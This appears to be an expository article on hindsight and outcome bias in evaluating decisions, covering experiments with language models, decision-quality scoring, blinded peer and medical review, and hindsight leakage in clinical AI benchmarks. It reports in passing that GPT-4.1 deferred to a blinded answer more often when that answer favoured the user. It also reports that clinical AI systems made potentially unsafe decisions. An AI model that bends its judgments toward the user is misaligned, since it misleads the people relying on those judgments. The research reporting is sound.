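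Jhang tested hindsight bias with 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. For example, a situation might describe someone knocking on a neighbour's door, and an outcome might be that the neighbour answers. Models estimated the probability of an outcome under four conditions, each in a separate call:

- **Foresight:** the model learned no outcome.
- **Hindsight with an instruction:** the model learned the outcome, and the prompt told it to set the outcome aside and predict from the situation alone.
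- **Hindsight without an instruction:** the model learned the outcome and answered the same retrospective question, but the prompt did not tell it to ignore the outcome.
- **Confirmation:** the model learned the outcome and then answered the original foresight question, so the correct probability was close to 100 percent.

Jhang predicted that estimates would be higher in hindsight than in foresight, even when the models were told to ignore the ending. The results did not support this prediction in any of the four configurations used to test it (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings). Average estimates were slightly lower in hindsight, and the upper limits for the shift ranged from −0.29 to −2.42 percentage points. The estimates of Fischhoff's students, who were also told to ignore the ending, shifted upwards by 9.2 points.

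Jhang did not predict the negative shifts, so he treats them as descriptive. They may mean the models overcorrected. Removing the instruction raised estimates by 3.93 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting. Both effects were below 5 points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

The situations came from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training. If so, their foresight estimates may already have reflected the dataset's answers. The experiment also concerned everyday events rather than decisions with serious consequences. It is evidence against a large hindsight bias in these models on this task, but it does not prove that they have none.

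How a prompt requests an estimate can matter more than whether it reveals the outcome. In some calls, Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, a format meant to reduce bias. In the confirmation condition, this format increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points. It also increased the hindsight shift in Gemini 3.8 Flash by 4.5 points at the model's higher setting. At the lower setting, the increase was 1.6 points, which was no longer significant once Jhang accounted for missing answers.

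### Lessons written after a chance failure

Some AI agents write lessons after completing a task and read them before the next one. ReasoningBank, one such system, uses different instructions after successes and failures. After a failure, it prompts the model to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent similar failures, but there may be nothing to prevent if the failure was only bad luck.

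Nakayashiki tested this situation by creating 256 versions of recurring tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each version included two tools that cost the same and a log of each tool's record over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 percent.

In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more result should not change the choice between them, because another failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2 to 83.8 percent, and another success would raise the worse tool's rate only from 60.4 to 60.6 percent.

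The experiment had several steps:

1. A scripted agent used either the better or the worse tool, and Nakayashiki assigned a success or a temporary failure.
2. A model read an account of this run and wrote a lesson, using ReasoningBank's instructions.
3. The same model, in a new session, received the log, the previous result and one note. The note could be the lesson, a lesson written after the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact about the task.
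4. The model named the tool it would use first in the next run.

Nakayashiki fixed the methods and analysis before the main experiment, which produced 90,084 valid answers from 11 models. When the better tool had failed by chance, models given a lesson drawn from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when they were given an irrelevant note. In both cases the models had the same log and knew about the failure, so the failure alone rarely misled them.

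The lesson also had little effect by itself. When models read it after the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool in 0.2 percent of cases. The harm came from combining the lesson with news of a failure. However, no group received a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of repeating the failure.

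#### Differences between models

The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The third and fourth columns show results with revised instructions for writing the lesson.

| Model | Original instructions | Added note on decision quality | One instruction for both results | Irrelevant note instead of a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
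| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

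Each model read lessons it had written itself, so these differences could come from how the models wrote the lessons, how they read them, or both. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool. In another, Grok 4.7 called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check."

Some lessons gave advice that was reasonable in one situation but not in another. For example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if the first tool failed during a run, an agent should try the other one. In the next session, it applied this advice to a new run and started with the worse tool. Nakayashiki did not measure how often this happened.

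A general tendency to obey notes cannot explain all of the effect either. Nakayashiki also gave the models a note to use the worse tool, with no reason given. Kimi K3 never followed it and Grok 4.7 almost never did, yet lessons they had written themselves misled both models.

#### When a failure may be informative

In half the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, meaning that one failure did not make another more likely. Nakayashiki found that the choice depended more on the previous result with a lesson than with an irrelevant note. The difference was 11.2 percentage points overall, 4.2 points in tasks with the statement and 18.1 points in tasks without it.

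When the log did not mention that failures were independent, a model might reasonably have assigned some probability to the better tool still being broken. In the example above, switching would be correct if that probability was above 28 percent, assuming that a broken tool always fails. But the prompt stated that both tools were operational, and the lesson contained no new evidence about them. When failures were independent, choosing the worse tool was a clear error.

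Lucky successes had much less effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it in 0.4 percent of cases when given the lesson from that success and in 0.3 percent when given an irrelevant note. The lesson's estimated effect on how much the choice depended on the result was 0.2 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.1 to 0.5). This rules out a large average effect in this experiment, but lessons from lucky successes could still be harmful in some cases.

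ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference between failures and successes, because they include the question of what went wrong only after a failure. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent cited the tool's reliability when it chose the better one but gave no reason when it chose the worse one.

#### Changing the instructions

Under the first revision, the model had to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the result. The revised instructions also stated that a single result does not prove a decision right or wrong, and that the lesson should recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. This reduced the average rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6 to 7.5 percent.

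The second revision used the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. This reduced the rate to 3.1 percent. Because the experiment tested these two changes together, it cannot show which one helped. Mistral Large 4 improved little or not at all with either revision.

Both revisions discourage changes, so they might also stop an agent from abandoning a tool that has really broken. Nakayashiki did not test this, because every failure in the experiment was temporary and ignoring it was always the right response. The study also did not test what happens when an agent accumulates many lessons. Nobody has yet repeated it, and language models carried out much of its design, analysis and review.

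### Blinding a model to the outcome

An agent meant to learn from results has to see them, but a judge model that only rates the quality of a past decision does not need to. A developer can hide the result from the judge model, which is impossible with a person who already knows it. A model's answer depends on what it learned in training and on the text in the current call, so if a new call leaves out the outcome, the model answers without having read it, even if another copy of the same model has. Jhang's foresight condition worked this way.

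Telling a model to ignore an outcome is different from leaving it out, because the outcome remains in the text and can still affect the answer. Christian and Mazor compared the two approaches using race and gender instead of outcomes. They gave GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision appeared in eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and in one version that mentioned neither.

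Each answer's score is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". The table shows the average distance from the same model's score when it was not given the person's race or gender. A distance of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.8.

| What the prompt asked the model to do | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Avoid discriminating | 2.48 | 4.85 |
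| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those of a model that never saw the information. Some instructions reduced the average advantage of one group over another, but they also changed individual decisions in ways unrelated to removing the information. Even rewriting the case did not help enough when the original remained in the conversation.

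Christian and Mazor then let the models consult a blinded copy of themselves. Both models mostly accepted the copy's answer, and their decisions moved closer to those of a blinded model than with any of the instructions. But they did not always accept it, and in a separate experiment about personal disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded answer more often when it favoured the user (83 percent) than when it did not (76 percent). A developer who wants a blinded rating should therefore use the copy's answer without letting a model that knows the outcome revise it.

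The models were also unreliable at hiding information themselves. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender, it consulted a copy of itself in only 24 percent of cases. In a third of those consultations, it revealed the person's gender through pronouns. Christian and Mazor did not test outcomes, and the much smaller shifts that Jhang found suggest that the harm from an instruction to ignore something depends on the model and the task. A call that leaves out the outcome avoids this uncertainty, provided nothing else in the case reveals the outcome.

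Starting a new call does not remove what a model learned in training. *ExAnte*, by Liu, Wei and colleagues, tested whether models could make predictions using only information from before a given date. The tasks included predicting stock prices and generating descriptions of events for Wikipedia. Even with an explicit cut-off date, the models often relied on later information. A judge model that reviews a bank's decisions from early 2008 may therefore draw on information about the financial crisis even if the prompt does not mention it. Using invented cases, or cases from after the model's training data ends, avoids this problem.

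## Scoring a decision by what was known when it was made

Decision analysts can score a decision before anyone knows its result, so neither outcome bias nor hindsight bias can affect the score. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) divides a decision into six elements. The frame defines the problem. Alternatives, information and values are the inputs, reasoning combines them into a choice, and commitment turns the choice into action.

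Suppose a drinks company is considering a new product. It could go wrong on any of the six:

| Element | What it covers | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Which problem to solve | The company asks how to launch the drink, but not whether to |
| Alternatives | What it could do | Nobody thinks of surveying customers first |
| Information | What it knows and believes about things it cannot control | It estimates demand from two enthusiastic shops |
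| Values | What it wants and what it would give up | Managers never discuss how large a loss they could accept |
| Reasoning | How it gets from these to the best option | It counts the profit from success but ignores the odds |
| Commitment | Whether it will act | It approves a launch without providing staff |

*Decision Quality*, a set of course slides by Bickel (2020), rates each element of a decision from 0 to 100 percent. A rating of 100 percent means that more effort would not be worthwhile, so a quick decision about a small matter can be rated 100 percent. Bickel illustrates faulty reasoning with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is 99 percent accurate. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9 percent chance of having the disease, because about 10 of every 1,000 people test positive without having it, compared with one who does have it. Many people think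 a positive result means they almost certainly have the disease.

The overall quality of a decision is "no better than the weakest link", according to Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016). An average could hide a serious fault, since five ratings of 90 percent and one of 10 percent average 77 percent. Strong elements often cannot make up for a weak one. The drinks company cannot choose a survey if nobody has suggested it, however carefully it compares two ways of launching. But the rule is a principle rather than a measured result, and it can be too strict. For example, a poor estimate of demand does no harm if every plausible estimate favours the same option.

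### A worked decision tree

A decision tree is a diagram that branches at each choice and each chance event. The analyst works backwards from the possible results, averaging them at each chance event and taking the best option at each choice.

Suppose that, based on the evidence, the new drink has a 40 percent chance of strong demand. In thousands of dollars, a national launch would earn 600 if demand is strong and lose 300 if it is weak. A regional launch would earn 250 or lose 50. The company could also spend 30 on a survey first, which would predict demand correctly 80 percent of the time whether it is strong or weak. The company is large enough to treat utility as equal to money.

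The survey will predict strong demand with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If it does, the chance of strong demand is 0.32 / 0.44, or 73 percent, and a national launch has the highest expected value, at about 355. If the survey predicts weak demand, the chance of strong demand falls to 14 percent. Either launch would then lose money on average, so the company should drop the drink. The expected value of this plan is 0.44 × 355 + 0.56 × 0 − 30, or about 126.

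| Option | If demand is strong | If demand is weak | Expected value | Loss compared with best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, then launch nationally or drop the drink | +450 on average | −90 on average | 126 | 0 |
| Launch regionally now | +250 | −50 | 70 | 56 |
| Launch nationally now | +600 | −300 | 60 | 66 |
| Drop the drink now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 126 |

The value of information is the increase in expected value from learning something before choosing. Information has this value only if it might change the choice. Without a survey, the company's best option has an expected value of 70. With a free survey, the expected value would be 156, so the company should pay up to 86 for one. If the company knew demand perfectly, it would earn 600 in 40 percent of cases and avoid every loss, for an expected value of 240. No research about demand could therefore be worth more than 170.

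The last column is an ex ante score. If the company launches nationally without a survey and the drink sells well, it earns 600, more than any other option would have brought. The decision still scores a loss of 66, because the score depends only on what was known when the decision was made.

### Comparing options over all possible results

Now suppose the company pays for the survey, which predicts weak demand, and drops the drink. Given that prediction, a national launch has an expected value of −171 and a regional launch −7, so dropping the drink is the best choice. A year later, a rival has great success with a similar drink. A critic may say that the decision cost the company 600, but this compares what happened with the best possible outcome. A counterfactual assessment compares the options over every result that was possible at the time of the decision.

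This comparison requires a model of the alternatives, including probabilities and payoffs for options that nobody tried. If the evidence before the survey had supported a 50 percent chance of strong demand, the chance after the survey would have been 20 percent. A regional launch would then have been worth +10, and dropping the drink would have been a mistake. Small errors in the model can reverse a close verdict like this one, but the expected loss from choosing the wrong option is then small.

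Missing an alternative can matter more. An evaluator who overlooks the survey will give an immediate regional launch a perfect score, even though that launch was worth 56 less than the best plan. The evaluator should use forecasts that the company wrote down beforehand, to keep hindsight bias out of the probabilities.

The evaluator also has to decide whose probabilities to use. Suppose a manager is 90 percent sure of strong demand because of a hunch. On that belief, a national launch is worth 510 and the survey is a waste of money, because the manager would launch regardless of the survey's result. The manager is reasoning soundly from poor information, and an evaluator who checked only whether the choice fit the manager's own beliefs would miss this fault.

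### Testing whether a model's choices are consistent

Consistency can nevertheless be tested without an answer key, which is why Helzner used it to study language models. The standard is expected utility, and the method estimates how closely a model's choices follow it. The probability of choosing option r is

P(r) = exp(α × EUᵣ) / Σⱼ exp(α × EUⱼ)

where EU is expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1, the sum covers all available options, and α measures sensitivity to differences in expected utility. At α = 0, the model chooses at random. As α rises, it chooses the best option more and more reliably.

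Helzner asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose which insurance claims to investigate and, in a second task, to choose between gambles on urns, some with uncertain contents. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how random its output is. In the urn task, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. This drop means that when two gambles' expected utilities differ by 0.02, the model chooses the better one about 74 percent of the time instead of 90 percent.

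GPT-4o's sensitivity also fell with temperature on the insurance task. Claude showed no clear trend on either task, but its insurance test could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more, so it could have missed one like GPT-4o's, which was about 25. The results therefore don't show that the two models respond differently. Both models are old, and Helzner presents the experiment as an illustration of the method.

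Helzner inferred the models' beliefs and values, along with α, from their choices in this experiment, and the data could not separate beliefs from values. A model that avoids urns with uncertain contents might dislike uncertainty or expect those urns to pay badly, and α could be high in either case. A low α may mean that the model chooses erratically or that it consistently follows a rule other than expected utility.

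Asking the model for its probabilities removes some of this ambiguity. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, first asked models for the probability of an event, then presented the same evidence in a new session with the costs of each mistake. Acting is the better choice when the probability of the event is at least

cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

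In one case, supporting a student who doesn't need it costs 100, and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. Support is therefore justified when the chance of dropping out is above 100 / 1,100, or about 9 percent. If a model estimates a 20 percent chance and withholds support, its decision is inconsistent with its own estimate, even if the student graduates.

This design separates two errors: changing a probability when only the costs have changed, and choosing an action that does not fit the stated probability. The six small models in the study often made both. Training them on their own initial probabilities, paired with the actions those probabilities implied, made their choices substantially more consistent, including on unfamiliar subjects. In some cases, the researchers left out one of the costs, so no calculation could justify either action. The correct response was to name the missing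 cost and make no decision.

A stated probability may not capture everything that influences a model's choice. If it did, someone who knew the probability could not predict the truth any better by also learning the choice. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical diagnoses in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. The models' choices revealed some information about the patient's condition that their stated probabilities left out, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

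### Correct diagnoses and unsafe decisions

Consistency tests do not check whether a model's beliefs fit the evidence. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined this more directly by replaying 300 medical cases in stages. At each stage, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then, recommended tests and treatment, and advised whether to discharge the patient.

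A judge model rated every decision for clinical validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Each decision received the score of its worst part. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds also rated every decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. The rates below are based on these human ratings and cover only runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis.

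| Source of cases | At least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm | At least one unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital, cardiology | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| US hospital, cardiology (MIMIC-IV) | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| Teaching cases, several specialties (ASCENT) | 39.6% | 24.3% |

The estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 43 to 67 percent for the first figure. A run with more decisions has more chances to include an unsafe one, but length alone does not explain the result, because 40.5 percent of the Chinese hospital runs with an acceptable diagnosis already had an unsafe decision at the first two stages after admission.

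The most common fault was failing to recommend something urgent. For example, a system might fail on the first day to recommend a drug that prevents blood clots, but still name the right disease at discharge. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6 percent of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2 percent of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

The judge model and the human raters knew the patient's final diagnosis. Chen and colleagues told the judge not to penalize a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it, but people told to ignore hindsight have often failed to. Nobody rated the decisions without knowing the diagnosis, so the audit cannot show how much this knowledge raised the harm ratings.

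The audit also could not fully assess what would have happened to patients under different care, because it replayed each case as it had happened. If a system requested a test the hospital had never performed, it received no result. Raters could judge only the foreseeable consequences of each recommendation.

### Objections to process scores

One objection is that raters may reward well-presented reasoning instead of good decisions. The earlier experiment with emotional wording showed that judge models are vulnerable to this. Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what produced a choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* that changes in agents' beliefs did not consistently explain changes in their preferred actions. Scoring the choices themselves, as Helzner does, reduces the influence of polished explanations. Chen and colleagues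 limited written justifications to 150 characters and had raters assess the specific recommendations.

Raters may also disagree about what a good decision is. Agreement among the clinical annotators, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but only 0.28 on validity and 0.23 on harm. The judge model rated 50 percent of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 percent under the human standard. Senior physicians can settle individual cases, but a different panel might apply a different standard. Anyone who publishes a rate of unsafe decisions should therefore say who set the standard.

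A third objection is that higher process scores may not lead to better results. In the drinks example they do on average, by definition, provided the probabilities and payoffs are right, but this isn't guaranteed for ratings of real decisions. The clinical audit couldn't test whether higher scores improve results because no patient received care based on the systems' recommendations. It does show that process and outcome scores can rank systems differently. Gemma-3-27B reached acceptable diagnoses more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its successful runs more often included a potentially unsafe decision.

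There is some evidence that criticizing the process improves later decisions. Chen and colleagues gave different kinds of feedback in 150 cases where a system had made an error. Simply rejecting the decision fixed the error 24.8 percent of the time, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed it 73.6 percent of the time. But new, unrelated safety problems followed 30.2 percent of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7 percent of the simple rejections.

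Checking process scores against results takes a lot of data, because luck affects the results. In the drinks example, surveying first is worth 56 more on average than an immediate regional launch. That difference would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance, after about 160 independent launches under each policy. The difference of 10 between regional and national launches would take more than 8,000 of each.

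## Hiding the outcome from the evaluator

Instructions to ignore a result often fail, so outcome-blind evaluation withholds the result until the evaluator has given a score. For a language model, this only requires a new call that omits the result, but it takes more planning with people, who can hear the result from colleagues or infer it from case files.

### A protocol for blind review

Suppose a hospital wants to review how its emergency doctors decide whether to send home patients with chest pain. It could proceed as follows:

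1. When making the decision, the doctor records the options, the information available, the estimated risks and the reasons for the choice.
2. The hospital freezes the record by storing a dated copy that nobody can edit. Any correction goes in a separate note with its own date.
3. Someone who will not score the case removes everything that came later, such as the result, later test reports and letters of complaint.
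4. At least two evaluators score the decision independently, using criteria that the hospital chose beforehand, and submit their scores.
5. The hospital then reveals what happened. Evaluators may give a second score, but the hospital keeps both scores and the reason for any change.

The first step is hard to make up for later, because hindsight can distort a doctor's memory of how worrying the patient seemed.

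The choice of cases can also reveal the outcome. If the hospital reviews a discharge only after a death, evaluators know how the case ended before they open the file. The hospital could instead mix 10 discharges that ended in death with 30 that ended well. Evaluators would know that a quarter of the patients died, but this would apply equally to every file, so it could not count against any particular doctor.

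### Journals that decide before the results exist

Some scientific journals follow a similar procedure when they choose what to publish. For a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers assess the plan and can suggest improvements. No results exist yet, so none can leak before the journal decides. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals offer this format. After acceptance, researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval.

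In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44 percent of registered reports and 96 percent of ordinary papers.

If this difference arose only because journals prefer positive results, journals would have to be about 30 times as likely to publish a positive result as a negative one. Researchers probably contribute too, by not writing up failed studies or by trying several analyses until one gives a positive result. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that less publication bias and fewer false positives explain part of the difference.

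However, the two groups of papers may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Researchers with a risky idea have more reason to choose a format that guarantees publication, and risky ideas fail more often. Researchers who choose registered reports may also be more careful than average in all their work. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers. The registered reports again had fewer supported hypotheses and more often followed some rigorous and transparent practices. Matching makes the papers more alike, but O'Mahony still considers the causal effect uncertain.

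A lower rate of positive results does not by itself mean better research. Soderberg and colleagues therefore asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). Half the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind in three stages:

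- The reviewer read the introduction and methods of the last study, then rated the paper on eight criteria, such as the rigour of the method and the importance of the question.
- The reviewer read that study's results and discussion, then rated the paper on seven more, such as the rigour of the analysis.
- The reviewer read the title and abstract, then gave four final ratings, including one for overall quality.

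Registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the method and analysis and for overall quality, but slight and uncertain for novelty. Because reviewers gave the first eight ratings before seeing the results, a preference for exciting findings cannot explain the higher ratings for method. But the researchers had chosen the format themselves, and every registered report in the comparison had passed a review of its plan. The higher ratings could reflect better researchers, stricter selection or improvements that reviewers suggested.

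Nosek et al. (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomized trial, which could separate the effect of the registered report format from the effect of who chooses it. In June 2026, a review of research on registered reports in psychology still described the evidence as limited (SIPS, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, 2026).

Journals can also hide the results of finished studies. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* describes a pilot at BMC Psychology in which authors submitted manuscripts without the results. Editors and reviewers provisionally accepted or rejected each manuscript on its rationale and methods, and could then review the results and discussion in a second stage. An earlier pilot at a politics journal suggested that authors and reviewers found this kind of review acceptable, but it involved few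 papers, and acceptability is weak evidence that the journal chose better studies.

Results-free review hides the results from reviewers, but the authors have seen them and may already have picked the analysis that gave the most attractive result. It also comes too late for reviewers to correct a badly designed experiment. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* is testing a compromise at several journals. When reviewers ask for further work, the journal accepts the authors' plan for the revision in principle, before anyone knows the new results.

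### Blinded case review in medicine

In short written cases, hiding the outcome can be as simple as deleting a sentence. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners at Erasmus Medical Center scored trainees' decisions in six cases with ambiguous diagnoses. The two versions of each case differed only in a final sentence about what happened to the patient. Each supervisor read three cases with good outcomes and three with bad ones.

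On a scale from 1 to 10, the average score was 6.26 after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one. Scores of 5 or below meant insufficient performance, so the same decision could pass or fail depending on its ending. Most of the supervisors' feedback was about the trainee's process, which suggests that asking evaluators to comment on the process is not enough to prevent outcome bias. The experiment had no version without an ending, so it cannot show what score a blinded supervisor would have given.

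*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* included cases without an outcome and found that outcome and hindsight bias affected physicians' judgments. According to the paper, short cases may understate the bias. A reviewer who has a full file and knows the patient did badly can search it for confirmation, such as an unusual heart tracing that had no clear meaning at the time.

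Hiding the outcome in a full file is much harder. Robinson and Mehta (2021), in *Bias in Radiology Litigation*, consider blinding impractical for most medical records but feasible for scans, because another radiologist can interpret the same image afresh. But an expert who receives a single scan from a lawyer already knows that something went wrong. Someone who has noticed a tumour on a scan will also find it hard to look at the image again without seeing the tumour.

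Under one proposal, an intermediary removes the patient's details and places the disputed scan among similar ones, some normal and some abnormal. The expert knows that at least one scan is the subject of a lawsuit, but not which. In one version, the expert interprets every scan. In another, the expert also reads the original radiologists' reports and judges whether each met the standard of care.

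The undisputed scans also provide a baseline. If an expert finds fault with half of the undisputed reports, criticism of the disputed one is weak evidence of negligence. Robinson and Mehta report that lawyers have used these methods in more than 130 lawsuits, and that the lawyers and radiologists found them reliable. But Robinson and Mehta run a company that sells the service, and users' satisfaction does not show that the blinded opinions were more accurate.

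### Experts who do not know who hired them

In American lawsuits, a "blinded expert" is usually one who does not know which side is paying, but who may know exactly what happened to the patient. This blinding guards against loyalty to a client, which can strongly influence an expert's findings. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, cite a study of X-rays from asbestos cases. Radiologists working for the plaintiffs found abnormalities in 95.9 percent of cases, while a second group, working for defence lawyers, found them in 4.5 percent.

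Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial in which two medical experts testified. They randomly varied whether the plaintiff's expert, the defendant's expert or neither was blinded. They designed the case so that the care was negligent, but only 46 percent of jurors found negligence when neither expert was blinded. Presenting a blinded expert roughly doubled a side's odds of a favourable verdict. Starting from 46 percent, this would mean about 63 percent of jurors finding negligence with a blinded expert for the plaintiff and about 30 percent with one for the defendant. Simulated damages rose or fell by more than $100,000.

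The experiment measured how persuasive blinded experts are, not how often they are right. Jurors also trusted the blinded defence expert more, even though the doctor had been negligent.

Lawyers can also be selective about which opinions they use. According to the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, which promotes the method, an intermediary sends the case file to an expert and returns a written opinion to the lawyer. The lawyer can drop an unfavourable opinion without telling the other side, but cannot then try a second blinded expert, and the intermediary certifies that the lawyer consulted only one.

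This limit is important because an expert's favourable opinion is much weaker evidence when the lawyer can consult several experts and present only a favourable one. Suppose 80 percent of experts would call careless treatment negligent, and 30 percent would say the same of careful treatment. A single expert's finding of negligence is then 2.7 times as likely if the treatment was careless as if it was careful. A lawyer who could consult three experts would get at least one finding of negligence in 99 percent of careless cases and 66 percent of careful ones, so the opinion presented would be only 1.5 times as likely if the treatment was careless.

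An expert who does not know who the client is can still show outcome bias. To prevent both this and bias toward the client, the intermediary would have to remove the client's name and any mention of the injury from the file.

### When someone wrote the file after the event

Removing the outcome is not enough if whoever wrote the remaining text already knew it. This problem is common in tests of AI systems that diagnose patients. Developers often build the test cases from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. The AI system reads a short description of the patient, orders tests and names a diagnosis. If it orders a test that the hospital never performed, another model, called a simulator, makes up the result.

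Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, used records of 27,489 emergency admissions to examine three routes by which hindsight could enter such tests:

- The simulator knows the patient's final diagnosis.
- The simulator reads a patient history that someone wrote after the diagnosis.
- The AI system reads a case description based on notes from after the diagnosis.

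Zhu and colleagues studied the simulators by training statistical models to predict diagnoses from real laboratory results, then applying the models to simulated ones. Telling a simulator the diagnosis raised the models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The retrospective history had a small but consistent effect. Even with both, simulated results never indicated the diagnosis more strongly than real ones did. The audit covered only laboratory results, and a simulator that writes a scan report in ordinary prose might reveal more about the diagnosis.

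The case description had a much larger effect. Four language models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses for the same 1,053 patients, using three different descriptions. The first reconstructed what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, such as the main complaint, vital signs and earlier illnesses. The second was a summary like those in existing tests, and the third was the history from the discharge summary.

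| What the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct after deletion of diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the patient's arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary like those in existing tests | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses made every description harder to diagnose but did not narrow the gaps between them. Other words still pointed to the diagnosis. For example, "melena", the medical term for black stools caused by bleeding, suggests a haemorrhage in the gut without naming it. A patient might have mentioned black stools on arrival, or an author who knew the diagnosis might have selected that detail from many others.

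Zhu and colleagues found these gaps in an exploratory analysis, after their planned tests of the simulators had found no leak. They then set a rule for a replication and repeated the comparison with 1,091 other patients. The summary raised accuracy by 11.1 points, and the discharge history raised it by 18.1.

These gaps are upper limits on the effect of hindsight. The database contains no notes from the emergency doctor's first conversation with the patient, so the reconstruction leaves out symptoms a doctor would have known about. Part of the gap may therefore come from information that a doctor would learn through ordinary questioning. The size of the gap also depended on the prompt, and it may differ for stronger models, since the ones tested were fairly small.

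Six AI agents that could order tests also scored higher with the retrospective text, by 7.2 points with the summary and 12.5 with the discharge history, but their ranking barely changed. Evaluations that use this text may therefore still be useful for comparing systems, even if they overstate how well the systems would diagnose new patients.

Selecting facts in hindsight can make a case easier even if every fact is true. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026), GPT-5.5 diagnosed 181 cases by asking for evidence one item at a time. After three requests, it was right in 33.1 percent of cases. The model then saw each completed case, without the diagnosis, and picked out the most useful facts. Given only the first three of these in a new call, it was right in 73.5 percent. Some of its own requests had produced nothing new, but when Ling gave it equal numbers of facts, it was still right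 in 63.0 percent of cases with the selected facts, compared with 33.1 percent with the facts it had requested.

The person who prepares a file for blind review should therefore not write a summary or choose the relevant facts. It is safer to keep every note from before the decision, including the irrelevant ones, and remove everything recorded after it. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend building test cases from information that staff recorded when the patient arrived, or at least reporting how well systems do with that information alone.

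### What a blinded evaluator loses

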